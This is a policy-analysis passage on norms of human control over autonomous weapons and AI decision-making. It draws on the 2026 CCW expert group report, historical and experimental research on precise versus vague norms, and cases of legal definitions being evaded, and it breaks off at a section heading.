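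Some governments accepted the chair's package even though they preferred the old order. A United Nations transcript records that Greece did so because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. That clarity answers much of the objection for anyone who reads the whole paragraph. However, officials often quote a phrase without the sentence that follows it, and the short phrase no longer contains "human control".

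### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The group was more precise about scope. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the opening of paragraph 25 of the final report. That passage covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by a human operating the system.

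According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of this paragraph just before the group adopted the report on 4 September. The paragraph covers a weapon because of what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. It does not cover a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets. An officer who sends a drone against a particular tank formation has made that choice. If she sends it to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, the drone selects the targets, and the paragraph applies.

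Brazil wanted to narrow the exclusion. It worried that a weapon could fall outside the paragraph because someone had named a target, even if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances in which it would attack. Israel answered that the human had already made the critical decision by choosing the target. The chair's recorded understandings explain what a group of targets is but do not mention circumstances.

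Even this paragraph contains an ambiguity that helped the group agree. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, and the chair said that "operating together" meant the same thing. Sari doubts this. Modern forces connect many sensors and computers in networks, and the part that finds a target today may play no role tomorrow. On a literal reading, a component could count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could contribute to one. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

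### What the group removed

Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross considered the July draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, though it wanted to add two of its proposed limits, one on targeting people and one on the kinds of objects a weapon may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also listed parts of the draft that it said states must keep, including a ban on using weapons whose effects no one can anticipate and limit, and a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

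The group had removed both by the time the report came out, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) that compares the published report with the draft of 5 June. The group had also removed the limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself, a review of later modifications, and a clause against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

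The magazine also lists as deleted a clause that stopped a weapon from substantially changing its mission without human approval. This may be partly wrong, because on the last day Turkey referred to a paragraph on functions that a weapon performs within mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being". Some version of the clause seems to have still been in the text then.

Several of the objections were reasonable. Israel argued that the law of war expects commanders to make a reasonable effort to assess harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States thought the ban on unpredictable effects repeated another clause. Italy doubted that limiting the number of attacks would be an effective form of control and feared it could lead to more weapons. South Korea thought the "scale of operation" already covered such a limit.

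But the dispute over the words "traceable" and "explainable" creates a problem for supporters of open wording, because parties are supposed to accept an open term now and argue about its meaning later. Russia, India and Israel complained that the meaning of such terms was unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions. Traceability, for instance, would mean recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct them. Turkey said that nobody could expect absolute predictability of a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The terms were still deleted, and some parties used their openness as a reason to delete them.

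The group made some of these cuts very late. On the afternoon of 3 September, Peru praised the draft's provisions on predictability, reliability and traceability, and Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same status as those three, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report the next evening. Presenting it a week later, the chair described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. That is much harder to test than traceability, because almost any commander can claim to understand a weapon, while an inspector can check traceability by asking to see a log.

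### A foundation, or agreement at the price of content

The chair called the report "a monumental result" and said the group could now continue from a stronger position than ever. The claim deserves to be taken seriously, because governments that had disagreed for over a decade now share a description of what they are discussing. Norway said the draft hardly reflected its ambitions but was a set of elements for future work, not the instrument itself. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

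Other statements suggest that states agreed on much less. Before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The following week, Russia called human control important but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

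If Turkey and Russia are right, it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would breach the control requirement without also breaching the existing law of war. Under Jurkovich's test, a norm must involve a specific action that others expect of a defined actor. The states are clearly defined actors, but the expected action depends on what each state chooses.

In Stimmer's terms, the group probably reached norm recognition. Its members agree that complying with the law of war takes control and human judgement, but disagree about what this requires. Even the term "norm recognition" may overstate their agreement, since Portugal and others wanted to base the requirement on international law more broadly, including human rights law, while Turkey and the United States wanted to tie it to the law of armed conflict.

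The first reading fits paragraph 25 fairly well, because the chair's recorded understandings narrow the paragraph's meaning and a later treaty could borrow it almost unchanged. The second reading fits the control requirement better. The requirement's vague phrase got much of its content from the measures in the December draft, and the group removed or weakened some of the most specific ones.

Supporters of the first reading can reply that negotiators can restore the deleted clauses from earlier drafts. But the removal of those clauses may also count against reading them into the text. When the chair explained paragraph 25, he noted that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose, which helps to show what the paragraph means. A government could similarly answer a claim that "control" implies a limit on the number of attacks by pointing out that the group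 had such a limit in its draft and took it out. South Korea's view that "scale" already covers the limit is a possible reply, but only for people who know the drafting history. An open term is therefore less open if the parties have already rejected details it might have included.

The process also only partly met Wiener's condition. Campaign groups spoke in the formal meetings, but Varella reports that the informal evening consultations in March took place without them. Delegations held informal talks again in September on some of the most disputed paragraphs.

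The convention's Review Conference took up the report in Geneva in the third week of November. The parties agreed on a two-year mandate for further work. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. More than 70 states, over half of the parties, had been ready to negotiate, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Austria had said in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the issues left over from the last one.

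Two more years of talks could still give "control and human judgement" some meaning if governments disclosed how they apply the phrase. For example, they could publish the largest area and the longest time over which they let a weapon search for targets, and other governments could then object to particular figures. Russia has little reason to volunteer such information, because it has told the others that these choices belong to each state.

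## Do specific norms hold better than vague ones?

Turkey and Russia could both accept the words "control and human judgement" in Geneva without planning to change anything they do. This one negotiation cannot show that a more specific norm would have held better, though people who favour bright lines will see it as proof that vague norms do not hold. Their claim needs evidence from norms that have had time to succeed or fail.

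Much of that evidence does not separate three properties a norm may have: precise text, breaches that are easy to observe, and acceptance by the people who have to obey it before anyone wrote it down. A ban on poison gas has all three, so its success does not show how much the precise text contributed.

### Where the claim comes from

In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the international lawyer Thomas Franck asked why governments mostly obey rules that no police force enforces. Part of his answer was "determinacy", or how clear a rule is about what a government may do. A government that breaks a clear rule has trouble finding an excuse, and other governments can tell when its excuse is bad.

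Franck also saw a problem with very simple rules, which he called "idiot rules". They sometimes produce absurd results, and people then lose respect for them. A more flexible rule can work just as well if a trusted court or committee decides what it means. Franck's argument therefore supports clear interpretation as much as short, exact texts.

Jeffrey Legro made the idea testable in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). He rated a norm's robustness by its specificity (how clearly people understand what it forbids), its durability (how long it has lasted and how well it has survived challenges) and its concordance (how widely governments accept it in diplomacy and treaties).

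Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, brought the claim to a much wider audience. They attribute to Franck, Legro and others the view that "clear and specific" norms are more likely to be effective than ambiguous and complex ones. They present it as one of several hypotheses for future research, alongside the idea that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well across countries. Legro had already tested the claim in one of the works they cite for it, with discouraging results.

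### Submarines, bombers and gas

Legro compared how well three prohibitions that governments had discussed between the world wars restrained the major powers in the Second World War. The submarine rules looked the strongest. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany and most other naval powers had accepted it. Governments had also banned the use of gas in 1925, although several reserved the right to use it in retaliation and the United States had not ratified the ban. The only rules on bombing cities were drafts that no government had adopted.

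The submarine rules collapsed first, although they should have lasted longest if robustness explained restraint. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war, apparently by mistake, and Germany then lifted its restrictions step by step. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until 1940, and neither used gas against the other.

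Legro found that military organisational culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how it ought to fight, explained the pattern better than the norms' robustness did. Germany's submarine force had prepared to attack merchant shipping, while the Royal Navy saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet and was slower to drop the rules. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland. Neither country's army was keen on gas. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency that prides itself on clearing claims quickly will treat human review as an obstacle, however well the legislature drafts the requirement.

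This is a serious problem for the view that a precise text holds by itself, but it is weaker evidence against precision than it seems. Legro's measure of robustness adds clarity and acceptance together, so a failed prediction does not show which of them failed. The submarine rules had also become dangerous to obey. They were clear about merchant ships that were unarmed and did not report submarines, but such ships were disappearing. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning could be sunk.

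After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the protocol. The protocol's precise wording allowed the judges to identify the breaches years later, but they did not base his sentence on them, because the British and American navies had done much the same.

### Two weapons taboos

Richard Price, in his work on chemical weapons, places more weight on acceptance. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, he argues that gas is no more terrible than other weapons, so its nature cannot explain why governments singled it out. Its association with poison, which governments had already prohibited, helped sustain the ban. Campaigners can construct such associations, but doing so is much easier when the older norm is strong.

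The strength of the norm against using nuclear weapons is even harder to attribute to a text, because the norm was unwritten for most of its history. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald traced American decisions from the bombing of Japan through the Korean and Vietnam wars to the Gulf War of 1991. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained of a taboo on atomic weapons and wanted to get rid of it. He failed, and by 1991 American officials gave little serious thought to using nuclear weapons. The 2017 treaty banning them does not bind any state that has them.

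The norm against using nuclear weapons is nevertheless very clear, for the reasons Schelling gave, and the world would learn of a breach within hours. The case shows that people can share a precise norm without drafting one. It cannot show how much the taboo contributed to restraint, since American leaders also feared retaliation and the precedent they would set. Tannenwald's choice of wars helps separate the taboo from fear of retaliation, because North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, although North Vietnam had allies that did.

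Later work suggests public acceptance of the nuclear taboo is weaker than its long record implies. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60% approved of ending the war instead with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. If the norm depends on acceptance, it must depend mainly on acceptance by officials and officers. Some of the 60% might also hesitate if the choice were real, since answering a survey is much easier than ordering a strike.

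### When circumstances change

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn have made the most direct attempt to determine how precision affects a norm under attack. In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), they studied norms that seemed to have lost their force, including those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. According to Simmons and Jo's summary in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019), Panke and Petersohn attribute this loss to active violation that nobody punishes.

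*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six case studies to examine why some challenged norms disappear while others only shrink in scope. Panke and Petersohn argue that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable the wider context is. If the context changes and the norm is precise, it dies because people cannot reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable context survives, but people narrow what it covers.

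A rule might require an officer to read each benefit claim before the agency refuses it. If AI becomes so cheap that no legislature will pay for the officers, the agency cannot reinterpret so specific a rule, and legislators who cannot defend it will repeal it. A duty to use "appropriate human judgement" could survive the same pressure, because the agency could decide that a monthly audit is appropriate. The vague norm would last longer, but claimants would not obviously be better off with it, since repeal at least requires a vote that people can oppose.

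The argument pairs precision with change and vagueness with stability, so precision is only part of its explanation for why norms fail. Six illustrative cases are also little evidence for a claim about how several factors combine.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, dispute that some of these norms died. They re-examined the norms on mercenaries, submarines, torture and declarations of war, and conclude that norms can survive high levels of non-compliance and that people modify or replace them far more often than they abandon them. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as survival. Percy and Sandholtz can count a norm as alive if governments still feel they have to justify breaking it, even if it no longer affects what they do. Such a norm would do little for a claimant whose refusal nobody read, but it is easier to revive than one that nobody mentions.

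Precise wording can also hide disagreement about the norm behind it. The whaling moratorium that took effect in 1986 set an exact limit by reducing commercial catches to zero. Bailey (2008) argues that it failed to take hold partly because the norm "proved unexpectedly ambiguous" and partly because it conflicted with other powerful norms. Governments can accept a limit of zero because they think whaling is wrong or because they want stocks to recover before whaling resumes, and these two groups disagree about keeping the limit once some whales become plentiful. A ban on autonomous weapons has the same weakness if some supporters object to machines killing people and others object only to unreliable machines.

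The norm against mercenaries is the reverse case, which Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, describes as a strong norm expressed in weak law. Under the main treaty definition, a fighter must meet six conditions to count as a mercenary, including being motivated essentially by the desire for private gain. That condition captures what many people dislike about mercenaries, but a court has no good way to establish a fighter's motive. A longer and more exact definition can therefore make a breach harder to prove.

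Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, compared the norm of nuclear disarmament, which belongs to a regime of treaties and institutions, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which stands largely alone. They found that surrounding treaties and institutions help norms last even when people dispute one of them. Precision is one of many influences in this literature, and *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* also discusses power, stigma, precedent and institutions.

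### Oil tankers

Ronald Mitchell's study of oil pollution comes closest to a controlled comparison. Tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater for the return voyage and wash out others, then pump the oily water into the sea before reaching port. According to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, about 0.4% of a cargo clung to the tanks, or 400 tons of oil per voyage for an average tanker.

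Governments tried two kinds of rule. The first limited how much oil a tanker could discharge. By the 1970s it allowed no more than 60 litres per nautical mile and, for the whole voyage, one fifteen-thousandth of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker carrying 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons instead of 400. The second required owners to install equipment, such as ballast water tanks kept completely separate from the oil.

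Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), found much higher compliance with the equipment rules. Companies had strong economic reasons to break both kinds of rule, and both applied to the same countries in the same years. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to the design of the rules rather than the goodwill of governments.

Both rules were precise, but violations of the equipment rule were easier to detect. A captain could exceed the limit of 60 litres per mile at night, hundreds of miles from land, and an inspector would have had to find the slick, trace it to one ship and show how much oil that ship had released. A missing ballast tank was visible to the shipyard that built the tanker, the society that certified it, the company that insured it and any port inspector who came aboard. Ports could also detain a ship without the right equipment. Mitchell (1994) argues in a companion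 article that the successful rules worked by preventing most violations.

This comparison is good evidence that being able to observe a breach matters more than precise wording, at least where people have a financial incentive to break the rule. However, the discharge rule applied to operators at sea on every voyage, whereas the equipment rule applied to owners making one large decision while their insurers watched. Some of the difference may come from how often people had a chance to break each rule.

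For human authority, a rule that "an officer must give every refusal at least ten minutes' thought" resembles a discharge limit, because the number is exact but a breach is hard to observe. A rule that the software must not release a refusal until the officer has opened the file is more like an equipment rule, since an inspector can test the software in an afternoon. However, a separate ballast tank keeps oil out of the water whatever the crew think about pollution, while an officer can open a file without thinking about the case.

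### Presidents who should have left

Presidential term limits are precise because the constitution states the maximum number of terms. A breach is hard to miss because everyone can see who is president. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onward to see how well these limits held.

About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term seriously tried to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded, according to a summary by three of the researchers, reproduced in Democracy Chronicles' *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints*. So roughly 22% stayed (⅓ × ⅔) and 78% left. These figures don't show whether precise limits hold better than vague ones, because no constitution has a vague limit, such as "an appropriate period", to compare them with. Some of the presidents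 who left may also have done so because they were tired or unpopular, or because their party wanted somebody else.

Presidents who stayed past their term limits generally used what Versteeg, quoted by the University of Virginia School of Law, calls "a series of legal strategies", such as amending the constitution, rather than ignoring it. A precise limit seems to discourage open defiance and push ambitious presidents towards changing the text or getting round it.

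Versteeg and colleagues found that judges mostly upheld presidents' attempts to stay in office, and they suggest that broad resistance movements may be more effective than courts at stopping them. This fits Weingast's model, in which even a clear limit fails if citizens don't mobilize to defend it. The finding also weakens the argument that a good court can make up for weak public support, since many of these courts depended on the president they were judging.

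Whether a limit holds also depends on how severe it is. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave for one term than one that excludes them for life, because they can hope to return. Both kinds of limit are equally precise. Similarly, a ministry might accept a rule that it must pause automated refusals until it hires enough officers, but fight hard against a permanent ban.

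### What vagueness does to a single person

Laboratory experiments can show how people reason when deciding whether to comply, which historical cases cannot, though the stakes are much smaller. In *The Effect of Specific and General Rules on Ethical Decisions*, Laetitia Mulder, Jennifer Jordan and Floor Rink (2015) ran five studies in which people saw either a specific or a general rule and then faced a tempting choice. Specific rules led to more ethical decisions. The researchers traced the effect to rationalisation, because people found it harder to convince themselves that a specific rule did not apply to what they wanted to do.

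An experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), looked at a different kind of uncertainty. In the basic version, a student chose between $6 for herself with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. Of 19 students, 14 (74%) chose the equal split. In another version, the screen hid the stranger's payments, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. The student could find out by clicking a button, at no cost.

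Of 32 students, 14 did not click. Among the 16 whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 6 (38%) chose the equal split. Many students who had seemed generous apparently just disliked being seen, or seeing themselves, as selfish, and were content to take the $6 if they could avoid knowing what it cost someone else.

The groups were small, but the result has held up fairly well. In the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments with 6,531 participants. About 40% of people avoided free information about how their choice affected others, and having the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by about 16 percentage points. The effect depends on the setting. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Zachary Grossman found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when ignorance was not the default. Joël van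 der Weele and colleagues (2014) found little sign of the effect when people were returning a favour.

Strictly speaking, these experiments did not test vague rules, because the students knew exactly what their options were and lacked only knowledge of the consequences. But the finding applies closely to nominal review. An officer who signs a refusal without opening the file is like a student who did not click the button to learn the consequences. Grossman's result suggests a simple remedy, putting the claimant's circumstances on the screen before the machine's draft, so that the officer has to make an effort not to know them. Lack of time would still be a problem for an officer with 84 seconds, because reading takes time.

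In *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel (2008) studied legal ambiguity in the laboratory. They examined it together with self-interest and social norms because someone who faces an unclear duty can interpret it according to what suits her or what her colleagues do. For example, a new officer who reads "adequate consideration" in the manual will look at how long the officer at the next desk takes.

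### Accountants who feared the regulator

Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) found almost the opposite of Mulder and colleagues. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, they asked experienced preparers of company accounts to classify a lease. American companies at the time generally preferred to call a lease "operating" because this kept the debt off the balance sheet. Under one exact test then in use, they could not do this if the lease covered 75% or more of the asset's useful life. Preparers using a less precise standard reported less aggressively than those using a more precise one. Their concern that regulators might second-guess them helps explain why.

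A small calculation shows how both results can be right. Suppose a company gains 10 by keeping a lease off its books and pays a penalty of 100 if a regulator rejects that decision. With a bright line at 75%, a lease of 74% carries no risk of a penalty, so the company keeps it off the books. With a vague standard, suppose a regulator who examines the lease has a 15% chance of rejecting the decision. If regulators examine every lease, the expected penalty is 15, so the company reports the debt. If they examine one lease in five, the expected penalty is 3, so the company hides the debt. The vague standard deters the company only if regulators examine more than two-thirds of such leases (10 ÷ 15).

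Richard Craswell and John Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) showed that legal uncertainty can make people either too careful or not careful enough. Vagueness made the accountants cautious because they were imagining a regulator and a lawsuit, whereas Mulder's participants had mainly their own consciences to satisfy, and vagueness made that easier.

Other accounting research supports this reading. Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley (2002) collected reports from 253 auditors on 515 attempts to manage earnings. When a standard was precise, managers tended to design transactions around it, and auditors were less likely to make them correct the accounts. When it was imprecise, managers relied more on doubtful judgements. Karim Jamal and Hun-Tong Tan (2010) found that less precise standards reduced aggressive reporting only when the auditor also favoured principles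 over rules. A vague norm thus seems to need an enforcer who is willing and able to consider its purpose.

The Pentagon reviews its own weapons under the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the states in Geneva would mostly judge themselves, so both are in the position of Mulder's participants. A bank that expects a data-protection authority to examine its lending is closer to the position of the accountants, provided the authority has enough staff to carry out the examinations.

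### Precision, observation and acceptance

The historical cases differ in enough ways to allow rough comparisons. The ratings below are judgements, and someone who already knows how a case ended can easily skew them to match the outcome.

| Norm | Precise text | Breach easy to observe | Accepted by those who had to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Yes | Partly: sinkings were visible, their circumstances often were not | More by governments than by navies | Collapsed early |
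| Limits on bombing cities | No | Partly: bombs were visible, the intended target was not | Weakly | Collapsed in 1940 |
| Ban on gas | Yes | Yes | Widely | Held between Britain and Germany |
| No use of nuclear weapons | None for decades | Yes | Increasingly after 1945 | Has held since 1945 |
| Limits on oil discharges | Yes | No | Weakly | Operators often ignored them |
| Tanker equipment | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Owners mostly complied |
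| Presidential term limits | Yes | Yes | Varies by country | About 22% of presidents overstayed |

The norms on gas and nuclear weapons differ mainly in their text, and both held. The limits on submarines and bombing also differ mainly in their text, and both failed, the more precise one first. These pairs give little support to the idea that exact wording makes a norm last.

The two tanker rules differ mainly in how easy breaches are to observe, and compliance with them differed greatly. The equipment rules also show that people will obey a norm they dislike if ports can check compliance and detain their ships. Acceptance matters much more where no outsider can check and enforce the norm. For example, only American officials' own restraint and fear of the consequences kept nuclear weapons out of Vietnam.

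Acceptance is the hardest of these properties to measure, because researchers often infer it from behaviour. If the only evidence that a navy never accepted a rule is that it broke the rule, non-acceptance can't explain the violation. Legro avoided this problem by looking at how the services trained and planned before the war. Simmons and Jo propose looking at support from governments and from others, such as publics, rebel groups and international organisations.

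Precision still has a role in this account. Finnemore and Sikkink note that writing a norm into institutions helps to settle what counts as a violation, and Mulder and colleagues found in experiments that specific wording makes it harder for people to excuse themselves. A precise text is therefore useful mainly when it describes something that other people can see. They cannot see whether a limit of "no more than 60 litres per mile" or a condition about a fighter's motives has been met.

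It is also hard to separate the effect of precise wording from the reasons governments chose it, because none of the historical studies assigned precise and vague wording to similar norms at random. Governments may write precise rules on subjects where they already agree, which would make precision look more effective than it is, or where they trust each other least, which would make it look less effective.

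### From tankers and presidents to AI

None of this research was about people handing decisions to AI. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* does consider AI, and treats norms as standards of appropriate behavior as well as law. Such standards can change as armed forces get used to a new weapon, before any treaty mentions it. A norm of human authority over drones may therefore have less time to become settled than the norm against gas, which could draw on a much older aversion to poison.

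The wartime cases are most relevant to the gravest decisions, such as a nuclear launch by a machine, which would be rare, dramatic and governed by a few states with no court above them. The comparison is limited because a breach of the Lima statement, unlike a breach of the nuclear taboo, might not be obvious.

The tanker case is a better guide to decisions about benefit claims, loans and job applications. Many organisations make these decisions every day, each has a commercial reason to cut corners, and no single breach attracts attention. Governments can also inspect and penalise these organisations. If the comparison is sound, a legislature would do better to regulate the software and the caseload than to specify how carefully an officer must think.

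Term limits are a less useful model for routine decisions. Everyone knows the date a president must leave office, but an agency has no comparable date on which its officers stop making decisions themselves. They may read every file in January and one in seven by December. Term limits still show that powerful people who face a clear rule will try to change it lawfully, so the procedure for amending a human-authority norm needs as much care as its wording.

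The laboratory effects probably hold in the agency in the same direction, but not at the same size. Officers have managers, targets and colleagues to copy, unlike a student alone at a screen with six dollars. Officers also do not keep the money saved when they sign without reading. The accounting experiments are closer to the agency's conditions because they used experienced professionals who had regulators in mind.

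The biggest doubt is whether the people who must apply the norm will accept it. The voters who want AI to stay under human control will not be running the benefits agency. Legro's work suggests paying attention to the beliefs of managers and officers, who may value speed more. California's law on medical refusals has an advantage here because it extended an existing rule about clinicians.

Simmons and Jo, writing about war crimes, offer a further reason to worry. They compare a norm's supporters to a portfolio of investments, which is safer when the investments do not all fall at once. Suppose ten governments support a norm and each has a 20% chance of abandoning it in the next decade. If they decide independently, the chance that six or more abandon it is about 0.6%. If a shared pressure leads them all to make the same decision, the chance is 20%.

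Cheaper AI is that kind of shared pressure. It lowers the cost of delegation for every ministry and bank at about the same time, so even a large number of supporters could all weaken together. Support from groups that don't save money by delegating, such as unions, churches, patients' groups and professional bodies, should be more dependable than pledges from another ten firms.

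## How definitions are evaded, and clauses that close the gaps

A ministry that wants the savings from cheaper AI rarely has to reject human authority in public, because it can keep the norm's wording while changing what it does in practice. Búzás calls this evasion when governments do it to international law. The sociologist Doreen McBarnet studied similar conduct among companies and their advisers and called it creative compliance, meaning using the letter of the law to defeat its spirit without being punished. They read the law closely to find a definition, threshold or exception they can use.

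People have evaded definitions by exploiting at least four features: a set of conditions that must all hold, a key word open to reinterpretation, a number, and a test they apply to themselves.

### Six conditions for a mercenary

Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war. Under the article, a fighter is a mercenary only if he meets all six conditions. He must have been recruited specially to fight in the conflict, and he must take a direct part in it. He must be motivated mainly by private gain and have been promised far more pay than comparable local soldiers. He must not be a national or resident of a warring party, or a member of a party's armed forces, and he must not have been sent by another state on official duty as one of its soldiers.

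Percy stresses how hard it is to prove a motive under this law, but a government that hires foreigners can avoid the question by enlisting them, because they then no longer meet the fifth condition. Papua New Guinea's 1997 contract with the British company Sandline provided for the company's men to serve as special constables, which let both parties argue that the men were not mercenaries. Like many loopholes, the fifth condition began as a reasonable exception, meant to protect members of the French Foreign Legion and Britain's Gurkha regiments.

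If a law applies only when several conditions are all met, an evader needs to fail only one and will pick the cheapest. Suppose an employer could escape a law on hiring software by spending €50,000 to remove the software's influence, €20,000 to soften the decision's effects, or €500 to relabel its workers as contractors. Evading the law costs €500, and tightening the first two conditions would not change that. Drafters should start with the condition that is cheapest to fail, but they tend to work hardest on the one that interests them most.

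### The meaning of "severe"

American law makes it a crime for officials abroad to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. On 1 August 2002, Jay Bybee, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memorandum on what "severe" meant. Under the memorandum, physical pain counted as severe only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The office's lawyers took this phrase from statutes on health benefits, which list severe pain as one sign of a medical emergency but do not define how much pain is severe. A second memorandum, signed the same day, approved waterboarding and other techniques for use on one detainee.

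The first memorandum leaked in June 2004, and the department soon withdrew it. That December, the department issued a replacement that rejected the definition. But according to a footnote in the replacement, the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard, so correcting the definition changed very little.

Many lawyers regard the memorandum as cover for an outright violation, and it is at best a borderline case of evasion in Búzás's sense, which requires conduct to be arguably legal. The memorandum worked for nearly two years because the office's opinions guide the rest of the executive branch and because this one was secret, so nobody outside could dispute it. OpenAI's weapons clause has a related weakness because it depends on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A benefits agency could weaken a norm in a similar way,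 on a smaller scale, by issuing guidance that counts an officer as having "read" a file once she has seen the software's summary of it. A drafter can make this harder by defining "read" in the norm itself, requiring the agency to publish its guidance, and giving someone other than the agency final authority over what the norm means.

### Enron and 3%

American companies in the 1990s could keep a separate entity's debts off their own balance sheets if an independent investor put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets and met some further conditions. The figure came from guidance on leasing deals. That guidance described 3% as a minimum and warned that some deals would need more, but accountants came to treat it as enough.

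In 1997 the energy company Enron set up an entity called Chewco to buy a partner's stake in one of its investment partnerships for $383 million. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of that, or 3%, to be outside equity. Barclays supplied most of the $11.5 million under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan and Enron treat it as equity. The bank also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. That left outsiders with only about $5 million at risk, or 1.3% of the price.

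Chewco therefore broke the rule, and Enron had to correct its accounts in November 2001. Bringing Chewco and the partnership onto its books cut the profits Enron had reported for 1997 to 2000 by about $405 million. If Barclays had not asked for the cash, an entity financed 97% by debt might have satisfied the equity test. In an article on the scandal, McBarnet argues that attention to Enron's frauds distracted people from how much of its accounting relied on creative compliance.

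The benefits agency's managers could plan around a ten-minute minimum for refusals in much the same way.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, concerns software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must notify candidates, commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement.

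An employer that weights the score and the interview at 50% each falls outside the first two tests, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. More importantly, the employer decides for itself whether the tests cover it and doesn't have to tell anyone what it concluded.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found no audit from the other 373 employers, some of which may have used no such tool, decided that their tool fell outside the definition, or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which of these employers, if any, broke the law.

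The state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department generally accepted the auditors' recommendations, which should improve its inspections, but employers whose tools the rules exclude will still not be covered.

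Of these cases, New York's is the most similar to AI decisions in general. It is also the hardest to interpret, because nobody outside the 373 companies knows how many of them evaded anything. In Enron's case, the company's papers showed what it intended.

### A general rule against avoidance

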